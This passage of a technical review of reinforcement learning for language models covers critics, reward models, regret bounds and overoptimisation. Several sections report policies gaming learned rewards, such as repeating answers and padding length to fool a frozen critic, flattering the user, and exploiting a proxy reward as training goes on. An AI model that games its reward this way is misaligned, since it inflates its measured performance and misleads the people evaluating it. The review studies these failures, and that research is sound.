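Shan and colleagues trace poor predictions to the critic's design. An ordinary critic scores a partial answer in one pass through the network. Working out whether half a proof will succeed can take many reasoning steps, and results from complexity theory suggest that a fixed number of layers cannot always carry them out. If so, a larger critic of the same kind should not help much. In their tests, ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters had similar errors.

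GenAC (generative actor-critic) uses a language model as its critic. About every 120 tokens, the critic writes out its reasoning and then rates the chance of success from 0 to 10. Its training reward is 1 − (r − v)², where r is the answer's final reward and v is the rating divided by 10.

The generative critics became more accurate as they got larger. On new problems from the training source, the generative critic's mean squared error was 0.053, compared with 0.067 for an ordinary critic. On AIME 2024 problems, its error was less than half the ordinary critic's. Given eight possible next passages of an answer, the generative critic picked the best one 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the ordinary critic and 12.5% for random guessing.

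The policy improved much less. After 200 training steps, GenAC averaged 51.9% on six maths tests, VC-PPO 50.4% and GRPO 50.2%. Two more VC-PPO runs reached 51.2% and 50.9%, but GenAC was run only once. GenAC leads the average of the three VC-PPO runs by about one point. Nearly all of that lead comes from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have 30 and 40 problems. On the other four tests, the two methods are within half a point of each other. GenAC also uses 2.1 times as much compute per step as PPO.

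### Critics with privileged information

Giving the critic information that the policy lacks can improve its predictions with less compute. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) work out in *Le Critique* which information is safe to use. The baseline stays unbiased if, given the text so far, the extra information does not depend on which token the policy chooses next. A reference solution meets this condition, as do other answers to the same prompt and their rewards. A critic given the answer's own final reward, which does not meet the condition, could predict that reward perfectly, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

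They tested this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using the critic only as a baseline. In a mixture of reasoning puzzles, the critic received the correct answer. In sudoku, where the policy filled in one cell per turn, the critic received the solved grid. When the task was to predict what programs do, it received three other answers and their rewards.

The policy with the informed critic earned the most reward in every setting, averaged over two or three runs. An ordinary critic did worse than a group average on sudoku and slightly worse on the program task. The informed critic had its largest reward advantage on sudoku, where it also improved the predictions most.

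This seems to conflict with Wei and colleagues' maths experiment, in which a reference solution greatly improved the critic but not the policy. The timing of the information may explain the difference. A solved grid shows immediately that a number is in the wrong cell, perhaps dozens of turns before the puzzle fails. In the maths experiment, the reference solution helped mainly when the answer was almost complete.

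For tasks without a reference solution, Venkatraman and colleagues propose TETHER, which mixes two baselines:

baseline = (1 − ρ) × average reward of the other answers + ρ × critic's prediction

Training starts with ρ = 0. After each batch, the program estimates which ρ would have predicted the rewards best and moves ρ towards that estimate for the next batch. A poor critic therefore has little influence early on. TETHER did better than an ordinary critic on all four tasks tested. It beat the group average on the reasoning puzzles and formal proofs, matched it on the program task and remained behind it on sudoku.

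### One step of improvement from a fixed dataset

Researchers in *offline* reinforcement learning already disagreed about whether accurate values lead to a good policy. In this setting, a program learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything out. Suppose it has recordings of one driver's trips over a year. It can estimate the value of each choice under that driver's habits fairly well, because the recordings show what happened next, and it can use those values to improve the policy once.

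Policy iteration would then evaluate the improved policy, but few of the recorded trips follow it, so the new estimates have larger errors. The next improvement tends to pick choices whose values are overestimated, and repeating the process compounds this maximisation bias.

*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener et al., 2021) therefore improved the policy only once and kept it close to the recorded behaviour. On much of D4RL, a standard set of recorded control tasks, this approach beat the published results of methods that repeatedly evaluate and improve the policy.

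In the example with states S and T, a program that stopped after one improvement would go Left and miss the better plan. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also found that repeated improvement steps can do better than a single step when the dataset is large and covers the possible actions well.

*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park et al., 2024) examines *policy extraction*, the step that turns values into a policy. One common method imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a high advantage. Another moves the policy's action in the direction that raises its predicted value, with a penalty for straying from the recorded actions.

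Switching from weighted imitation to the second method often improved results substantially, and how the policy was extracted from the values often mattered more than how the values were learned. Policies also failed in situations that the recordings did not cover, and better values for the recorded situations would not fix those failures. With language models, GenAC's clearly better critic likewise produced only a small gain.

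Later, *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park et al., 2025) found that standard offline methods stopped improving on long tasks well short of the best possible performance, even with up to 1,000 times the usual amount of data. The paper attributes this largely to errors in the values, which build up when a program learns each value from the next one over many steps. VC-PPO avoids this source of error by training its critic with λ = 1, on final rewards alone.

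### Using a frozen critic as the reward

*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) relies on a critic far more heavily than the other studies. Its method, reward-free policy optimisation (RFPO), freezes a pretrained critic and uses its prediction at the end of an answer as the reward. The critic also provides the baseline. Like a one-step offline method, RFPO does policy evaluation only once, but it then updates the policy hundreds of times with no KL penalty.

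The critic came from an ordinary PPO run on maths problems with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. RFPO uses no verifier while it trains the policy, but the critic had already learned from about 563,000 answers that a verifier had marked.

In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the critic scored the correct one higher 96% of the time. But many of those pairs come from different problems, so a critic can do well just by predicting which problem is easier. For two attempts at the same problem, the figure was 84%, and when both attempts were complete, it was 75%. After the first 256 tokens of an answer, the critic reached 96% across problems but only 53% within a problem, which is close to guessing. At that point, its scores reflected the difficulty of the problem much more than the quality of the attempt.

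Li and colleagues found that the raw predicted score was unsafe to use as a reward. Among attempts at the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones received lower scores. In an early run that used the raw score, the policy shortened its answers by 73% within 100 updates, and validation accuracy fell by 17 points.

RFPO therefore corrects the score for length, then gives a reward of 1 if the corrected score passes a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The correction and threshold come from 512 answers marked by the verifier, and the reward agreed with the verifier on 93.4% of them.

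After 300 updates, the policy averaged 41.1% on four tests, compared with 40.0% at the start and 41.8% for PPO with the verifier. That is one checkpoint from one of three RFPO runs. Regular validation on two of the tests shows how well the gains lasted:

| | AIME 2026, peak | AIME 2026, last ten checks | AMC 2023, peak | AMC 2023, last ten checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 21.2 | 21.2 | 73.6 | 73.6 |
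| PPO with the verifier | 25.0 | 22.5 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
| RFPO, average of three runs | 25.7 | 22.1 | 76.6 | 72.3 |

The RFPO runs lasted between 310 and 378 updates and none collapsed, but by the end they had lost most of their peak gain on AIME, and the AMC score was slightly below where it started. PPO with the verifier also lost much of its gain. RFPO did about as well as PPO here partly because the policy had already been through 700 PPO updates, which left little for either method to improve.

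The policy also showed signs of exploiting the critic. At first, RFPO's reward accepted between 0.5 and 1 percentage point more answers than the verifier did. By update 300, the gap was 4.5 to 5.4 points. Over the same period, the share of correct training answers rose only from about 52% to 53–54%, so most of the rise in reward did not come from more correct answers. The critic's ranking of answers did not get measurably worse, but more wrong answers passed the fixed threshold. Using the verifier for a random half of the answers reduced the final gap to 1.3 points.

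Exploitation was much worse when the policy received the length-corrected score instead of a 1 or 0. In one such run, the AIME score peaked at 29.2%, higher than with the verifier, and then fell to 16.2%. By update 250, the policy was stating its answer 68 times per response, up from about twice at the start, and nearly every response hit the length limit. A threshold gives the policy less incentive to keep raising the score, because the reward stays at 1 once an answer passes.

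Freezing the critic cut the time per update by 28%, so a 300-update run took 281 GPU-hours instead of 388. The PPO run that produced the critic and the starting policy took about 900 GPU-hours, so a developer would have to reuse the critic many times to save that much computing time.

The critic can also score unfinished answers, which a verifier cannot do. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, about half the training answers were incomplete, but RFPO still averaged 47.6% on validation, compared with 46.6% for PPO with the verifier, in one run each. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, fewer than 1% of answers were complete and the critic's scores became unreliable. The share of training problems the policy solved within the limit rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, but its validation accuracy when it had room to finish fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

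## Does an accurate reward model produce a good policy?

RFPO's reward closely matched the verifier at first, but as the policy changed, it scored more wrong answers as correct. A reward model that is accurate on the old policy's answers can likewise be wrong about the new policy's answers. A short derivation shows how much true reward can be lost as a result.

### From prediction error to regret

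Let r be the true reward and r̂ the predicted one, and let J(π) and Ĵ(π) be their averages under a policy π. The best policy is π*. The trained policy, π̂, has the highest predicted reward of all policies. Its regret splits into three parts:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle part can't be positive, because no policy has a higher predicted reward than π̂. Each of the others is at most the average size of the reward model's error under that policy, so

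regret ≤ average of |r − r̂| under π* + average of |r − r̂| under π̂

If the reward model's error never exceeds ε on any answer, the regret is at most 2ε. The worst case is a reward model that scores the best answer ε too low and another answer ε too high. A KL penalty with weight β can increase the regret by up to β times the KL divergence between the best policy and the reference policy, because the trained policy gives up some predicted reward to stay close to the reference policy.

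The limit of 2ε applies to a single decision. Liu and colleagues note that many RLHF methods treat a whole answer as one decision, so the limit covers the whole answer. A program that collects a reward at every step can lose up to 2ε at each step, for a discounted total of up to 2ε/(1 − γ).

Developers can't check the error on every possible answer. They usually know only its average on a dataset, which might come from the reference policy. To find the average under the trained policy, one has to multiply each answer's error by how much more often the trained policy gives that answer:

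average of |r − r̂| under π̂ = average under π_ref of (π̂(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) · |r − r̂|

If the policy gives no answer more than 50 times as often as it appears in the data, a reward model with an average error of 0.01 on the data has an average error of at most 0.5 on the policy's answers. Without some limit on this ratio, a small average error on the data doesn't guarantee a small one on the policy's answers.

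A cleverer way of using the reward model can't remove this dependence on coverage, as Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved. They measure the reward model by its average squared error ε² on the reference policy's answers. They measure coverage by C, the average of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over the best policy's answers. If the best policy always gives an answer that the reference policy gives 1% of the time, C is 100. For any method that works from the reference policy's samples and the reward model's scores, there is a case in which the regret is at least

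¼ · √(C · ε²)

With C = 100 and a typical error of 0.1, that comes to 0.25.

### A rare answer with a large error

Suppose a model can give three answers, A, B and C, and the reward model is wrong only about C.

| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.39 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.01 | −2 | 4 |

The error on C is 6, but C is so rare that the average error on the reference policy's answers is only 0.06. If a developer drew pairs of different answers from the reference policy, the reward model would rank 96% of them correctly. The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, gives these results:

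| KL strength β | Probability of C | Average error | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 1.0% | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.370 |
| 4 | 2.4% | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.396 |
| 2 | 5.6% | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.376 |
| 1 | 24.7% | 1.48 | 1.47 | −0.014 |
| 0.5 | 89.5% | 5.37 | 3.67 | −1.70 |

With a strong penalty, the policy mostly moves probability from A to B, and the true reward rises slightly. As the penalty weakens, C comes to dominate, because the formula weights each answer exponentially by its predicted reward. At β = 0.5, C is about 90 times as common as under the reference policy, so the average error is also about 90 times as large. With an accurate reward model, the true reward at the same β would have been 0.83. The predicted reward rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only that number would think the policy was steadily improving.

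The damage also depends on how the developer uses the scores. In *best-of-N sampling*, the reference policy writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. In this example, the true reward peaks at 0.78 with N = 6, falls to about zero at N = 40 and reaches −0.90 at N = 100, when the sample contains C 63% of the time. The peak is nearly twice the highest true reward that any value of β can achieve. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it would make the same choices if C's predicted reward were 1.1 instead of 4.

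*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues against using squared error to judge reward models for best-of-N, because doubling every score changes the squared error but not the answer that best-of-N picks. The paper proves that best-of-N is optimal when the reward model is judged by how well it predicts which of two answers wins, and the result by its win rate. It still adds regularisation against reward hacking.

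### When the best-fitting reward fails

C did harm because the reward model was badly wrong about it. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that such an error can remain however much data is collected, even when the reward model has the right form and people choose as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts.

Their example has four actions, here called W, X, Y and Z. The reward is a weighted sum of two features, and the reward model has to learn the true weights, which are −1 and 0.1.

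| Action | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| X | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

All but one of the n comparisons are between W and X. These two actions differ only in the second feature, so as n grows, the comparisons determine that feature's weight more precisely but provide no information about the first feature's weight. The remaining comparison is between X and Y. Y is better by one point, but under the Bradley–Terry formula X still has a 27% chance of winning.

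If X wins, the best-fitting reward model gives the first feature a positive weight. The policy then chooses W or X and loses at least one point compared with Z. More comparisons of W and X would not help. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at least 0.1 for any n above 1, although the reward model fits nearly all the data as well as possible.

A pessimistic method does better with the same comparisons. It finds the range of weights that are plausible given the data and scores each policy by the lowest reward that any weights in that range would give it. The first feature's weight is estimated from only one comparison and could still be very negative, so W and X get low scores. The second feature's weight is well established, so the policy can safely choose Z, even though Z never appeared in a comparison. With high probability, the regret is at most proportional to 1/√n.

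The guarantee requires the data to cover only the best policy's features, not every policy's. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the pessimistic method's worst case by more than a constant factor. Their proofs assume a reward that is linear in known features. For other rewards, their bound on the reward model's error includes a term that does not disappear with more data. The pessimistic method can't be applied directly to neural networks, but they regard the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy as a rough substitute. In the three-answer example, that penalty was strong enough at β = 4 but too weak at β = 1.

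### Hackable rewards

One could instead ask for a reward model that is safe to optimise without any penalty. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define what that would require. A proxy reward, meaning one that stands in for the true reward, is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

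Moving from a policy π to another policy π′ can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If no pair of policies allows this, the proxy is unhackable.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a clean attic a higher score than a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with nothing in between. Any gain on this proxy is at least one point, and neglecting the kitchen loses at most one, so the owner is never worse off when the proxy score rises.

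The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, while another cleans only the attic. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward from 0.5 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 1.5 to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies that can randomise, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The result still holds among policies that score well on the proxy. Language models sample their words, so in practice every learned reward is hackable.

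The definition is strict because a bad pair of policies need only exist, even if training would never move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens their conclusion that learned rewards may be better as aids to training than as goals to maximise.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes defining reward hacking by the outcome of training. As *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) summarises it, the proxy must be correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the policy with less true reward than the reference policy. In the three-answer example, the correlation is 0.46. By this definition, the policies with β = 1 and β = 0.5 are hacking and the one with β = 2 is not, although it has already passed the peak.

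### The geometry of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) explains geometrically why the true reward often rises before it falls as a policy is optimised for a proxy reward.

Ho and Ermon describe each policy by its occupancy measure, which is how often it visits each state and takes each action there. A policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. A reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of occupancy measures, and a policy's return increases as its occupancy measure moves in that direction. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, because the frequencies can't be negative and must be consistent with the environment's transition probabilities.

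Suppose a language model makes two separate choices in each answer, whether to explain its reasoning and whether to flatter the user. The true reward is 2 for an explanation and −1 for flattery, but the proxy gives 1 for each. The two frequencies form a square, with each side running from 0% to 100%. Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest:

| Stage | Answers with an explanation | Answers with flattery | Proxy reward | True reward |
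|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 20% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Reaching the edge | 100% | 70% | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| End | 100% | 100% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

At first both frequencies rise equally, and the gain from explanations outweighs the harm from flattery. Once every answer has an explanation, the policy can raise the proxy further only by flattering more often, which lowers the true reward.

In general, if the angle between the true and proxy reward directions is less than 90 degrees, optimising the proxy raises the true reward until the policy meets a boundary. At each boundary the policy has to change direction, which may lower the true reward. A drop is less likely when the angle is small, but becomes more likely as optimisation continues, because the policy's direction of travel turns further away from the proxy's direction.

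Karwowski and colleagues tested how often such drops occur in small artificial environments such as grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. The true reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of the experiments. The figure depends on how they generated the environments and rewards, so it is not an estimate for real applications. They also derived a rule for stopping early, which prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

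In a comment on the blog post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, which presents the paper, John Wentworth objected that this account misses the central problem. He argued that approximation errors alone are harmless, because optimising a proxy that is within ε of the true reward everywhere loses at most 2ε of true reward. The serious failures, he said, happen when the proxy stops being even roughly right in new circumstances, as when a British bounty on dead snakes led people to farm snakes.

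A co-author of the paper replied that the difference lies in how one measures the distance between rewards. The paper's angle gives weight to all states and actions, while two rewards may seem close only on the behaviour that people have seen so far. In the three-answer example, the correlation between the true and predicted rewards is 0.46 under the reference policy, but −0.84 if all three answers count equally. A developer who has only the reference policy's answers can estimate the first correlation but not the second.

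### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

Even a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly may be of little use in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow if the reward model has low *reward variance*, meaning it gives similar scores to all the answers the policy is likely to produce.

Suppose a policy gives a right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. One reward model scores the right answer 0.51 and the wrong one 0.50, while another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both rank the answers correctly, but the right answer's advantage is 0.005 with the first model and 0.4 with the second, so the policy's first update is 80 times as large with the second model.

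Multiplying all the scores by a constant would fix this example, but it doesn't always work. A reward model might use most of its range to separate terrible answers from ordinary ones. If the policy never gives terrible answers, the differences between the answers it does give remain small compared with the full range.

A small first update would not matter much if later updates grew quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that they can't, because when the variance is low, the rate at which the updates can grow is low too. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

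(average reward variance under the initial policy)^(−1/3)

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times as long. This minimum applies to the true reward as well as the predicted one.

In a simplified setting where each answer's probability can change independently, they prove that a policy can learn arbitrarily slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model. It can learn quickly from one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly, provided that model gives a single good answer a much higher score than all the others. They also prove, in the same setting, that the best reward model depends on the policy. If a model singles out a good answer that one policy almost never gives, that policy learns little from it, while another may learn quickly.

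To test this on language models, they trained Pythia-2.8B on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from the policy itself and from other models. They made another by compressing the differences between the true rewards while keeping the ranking. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they measured the variance and ranking accuracy of each. This table shows three of the five mixtures:

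| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

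The compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the compressed model, which was built to be both accurate and slow. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94, but all these correlations come from only a handful of reward models.

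A reward model's accuracy matters more the longer the policy is trained. When policies were trained on learned reward models, their true reward levelled off sooner than when they were trained on the true reward itself, and could then fall. Policies trained on more accurate models also tended to reach a given true reward while moving less from the initial policy.

Razin and colleagues find that their conclusions also apply to GRPO, even though it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which should make small differences in score count for more. For best-of-N sampling, however, variance does not matter, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

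### Errors that speed up learning

A reward model can also help by being wrong. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied policies that get stuck on mediocre answers. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. In the simplest version of their theory, the training signal for an answer is its probability times its advantage:

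best answer: 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016

mediocre answer: 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284

The mediocre answer's signal is about 18 times as strong, so the policy learns to produce it more often and the best answer becomes even rarer. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, the best answer has an advantage of only about 0.2 and almost never appears, so progress stalls. If the reward model wrongly scored the mediocre answer at −1, only the best answer would have a positive advantage, and the policy would move straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay in reaching the best answer can be arbitrarily long if that answer is rare enough at the start. Their proof treats the answers as unrelated, so learning a mediocre answer that resembles the best one may not cause this delay.

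The same effect can arise with verifiable rewards that give partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions in each answer. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only if the model followed both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, the model could end up learning only that one with partial credit, but both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally easy, both versions tended to work. In some exceptions, the model learned both instructions with partial credit but not with the all-or-nothing reward, so initial difficulty isn't the only factor.

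They also prove that errors on answers with a low initial probability have a negligible effect on training. This guarantee covers a fixed amount of training, and the longer the training, the lower that probability must be, shrinking exponentially. With typical values for the other quantities in the formula, and a tolerance of 0.1 for the change in the policy, the guarantee holds only if the wrongly scored answers have a total initial probability below about five in a million for one unit of training time, or two in ten billion for two units. The result is consistent with the three-answer example, in which an error on a 1% answer ruined the policy, because that example describes the policy after full optimisation.

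### How well benchmarks predict trained policies

Most benchmarks for reward models measure ranking accuracy on a fixed set of answers. A developer who uses them to choose a reward model assumes that a higher score leads to a better policy.

Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, whose scores on the benchmark RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed between language models, so no single ranking of the reward models could have identified the best one for every language model. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every language model and produced the largest rise in predicted reward, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much.

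Shang and colleagues ran a larger comparison with 13 reward models and four language models. They also devised a measure that ignores a wrong ranking if the reward model scores all the worse answers below the policy's current average, since the policy is unlikely to move towards such answers. This measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But the correlations stayed below 0.4 for every version of accuracy they tried, and some were negative. Like Razin and colleagues, they used another reward model as the true reward, but they saw similar trends when a GPT model judged the trained policies.

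Benchmarks for narrower purposes have the same weakness. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.37 with the ranking of the policies that PPO produced from them, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two older benchmarks. It also scored 0.93 on NDCG, a ranking measure that gives more weight to the top places. This score is less impressive than it looks, because the benchmark with a correlation of 0.03 scored 0.66.

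*R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. The accuracy of their verdicts on three benchmarks had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the performance of the policies trained with them. On one benchmark, HelpSteer3, the reward models all scored between 73% and 76%, so accuracy barely distinguished them. The most encouraging result was a correlation of 0.95, on the same benchmark, for a score that also considers whether the reasons are sound. A reward model that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason, such as that the answer is longer, may well fail when the policy starts to write differently.

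*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of different sizes, up to 72 billion parameters. The largest gave the best results on Arena-Hard after adjusting for style, and accuracy on the AIME 2025 problems was about 3% higher than with the 7-billion-parameter reward model. But a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better policy, and how easily the policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. With the smallest reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers, while with the largest, answer length stayed much more stable. A test on a fixed set of answers can't detect this problem, because the long answers appear only once the policy starts to optimise the reward.

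## How learned reward models fail under optimisation

Researchers can see a reward model fail only by tracking the true reward while a policy trains on the predicted one. Using human judges to measure the true reward is expensive because they would have to score new answers at every stage of training. The best-known experiments therefore replace the judges with a second reward model, or use games and simulated robots for which a program can compute the true reward.

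### Overoptimisation against a synthetic judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first extensive measurements of overoptimisation in language models. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. The experiment had four steps:

1. A policy based on GPT-3 wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions.
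2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the answer it scored higher.
3. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.
4. They optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and recorded both scores.

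The gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL distance from the initial policy. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward, R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

A larger α gives a larger gain, and a larger β makes the gain peak sooner and fall faster. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 with about 150 samples and drops to 0.75 with 22,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

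For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. PPO moved the policy much further than best-of-n did for the same gain, so equal KL distances don't mean equal amounts of optimisation. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy reward, though PPO reached a higher peak.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then

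expected gain in gold reward = gain in proxy reward × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, the policy still gains half of what the proxy predicts. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it stops helping.

### Larger reward models and more comparisons

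Larger proxies reached higher peaks. For PPO, α was nearly the same for all of them, while β fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew.

More comparisons also helped, but proxies of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. Training on four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to it.

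A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance. A KL penalty only made the policy stop sooner, without improving the gold reward at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Earlier work found no simple formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 samples. This peak grew very slowly, roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

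Their theory gives a limit on the gain of any policy:

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across answers, K is the largest KL distance allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and, in this theory, provide no information about any others. The best of 2M draws from a normal distribution is only slightly better than the best of M. If p is 1 and K is large, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%.

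The formula suggests that a developer should let the KL distance grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller distance wastes information, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

The evidence for slow growth is strong, but the exact formula is less certain. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation, and the plain logarithm explained 99.0%. The explanation is doubtful too, because the theory assumes that answers are unrelated. All the test prompts were new, so the proxies must have generalised from the answers in their training data, and the theory represents this generalisation only through p. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy rather than training a new one.

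In both studies the gold model stands in for people, so neither measures the further gap between people's labels and what they actually want.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO would avoid overoptimisation if the only cause were querying a reward model on unfamiliar answers. Rafailov, one of DPO's inventors, tested this with Chittepu and other colleagues in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using DPO and two other direct methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones.

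With all three methods, the policy's win rate rose and then fell as it moved further from the reference policy. With a weak penalty, the largest models usually performed best after a quarter of the training data and got worse from then on. The smallest model moved furthest and began to decline almost at once.

IPO declined least, with little or no decline for the largest model. DPO's objective always improves when the gap between the chosen and rejected answers widens, while IPO's objective has a fixed target gap and penalises the policy for exceeding it.

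Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL distance. But a quadratic curve in the square root of that distance did about as well, so the formula's fit doesn't show that the cause is the same. The policy also had no separate reward model to exploit.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that the comparisons don't determine how much probability unjudged answers should get, which also makes likelihood displacement possible. For example, if two annotators disagree about a pair of answers, DPO can fit their judgements perfectly while moving nearly all the probability to a third answer that nobody judged.

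To test whether this happens only in language models, they trained a small network to choose paths through a tree, using a single comparison between two paths. All three methods moved substantial probability to some paths that were not in the data.

In the experiments, win rates at first improved as the preferred summaries became less probable (likelihood displacement), and dropped only when their probability fell too far. A developer would have trouble finding this turning point from the training statistics. Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs had no visible relation to the win rate.

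Summary length was only part of the problem, since adding a length penalty changed the curve but did not remove the hump. Length predicted the implicit reward better in smaller models than in larger ones, which suggests that weaker models rely more on simple features.

### Training on an offline or frozen reward

Game-playing programs had failed in similar ways years earlier. When Christiano and colleagues trained their reward model only on comparisons collected at the start of training, their Pong program learned to avoid losing points but not to score any.

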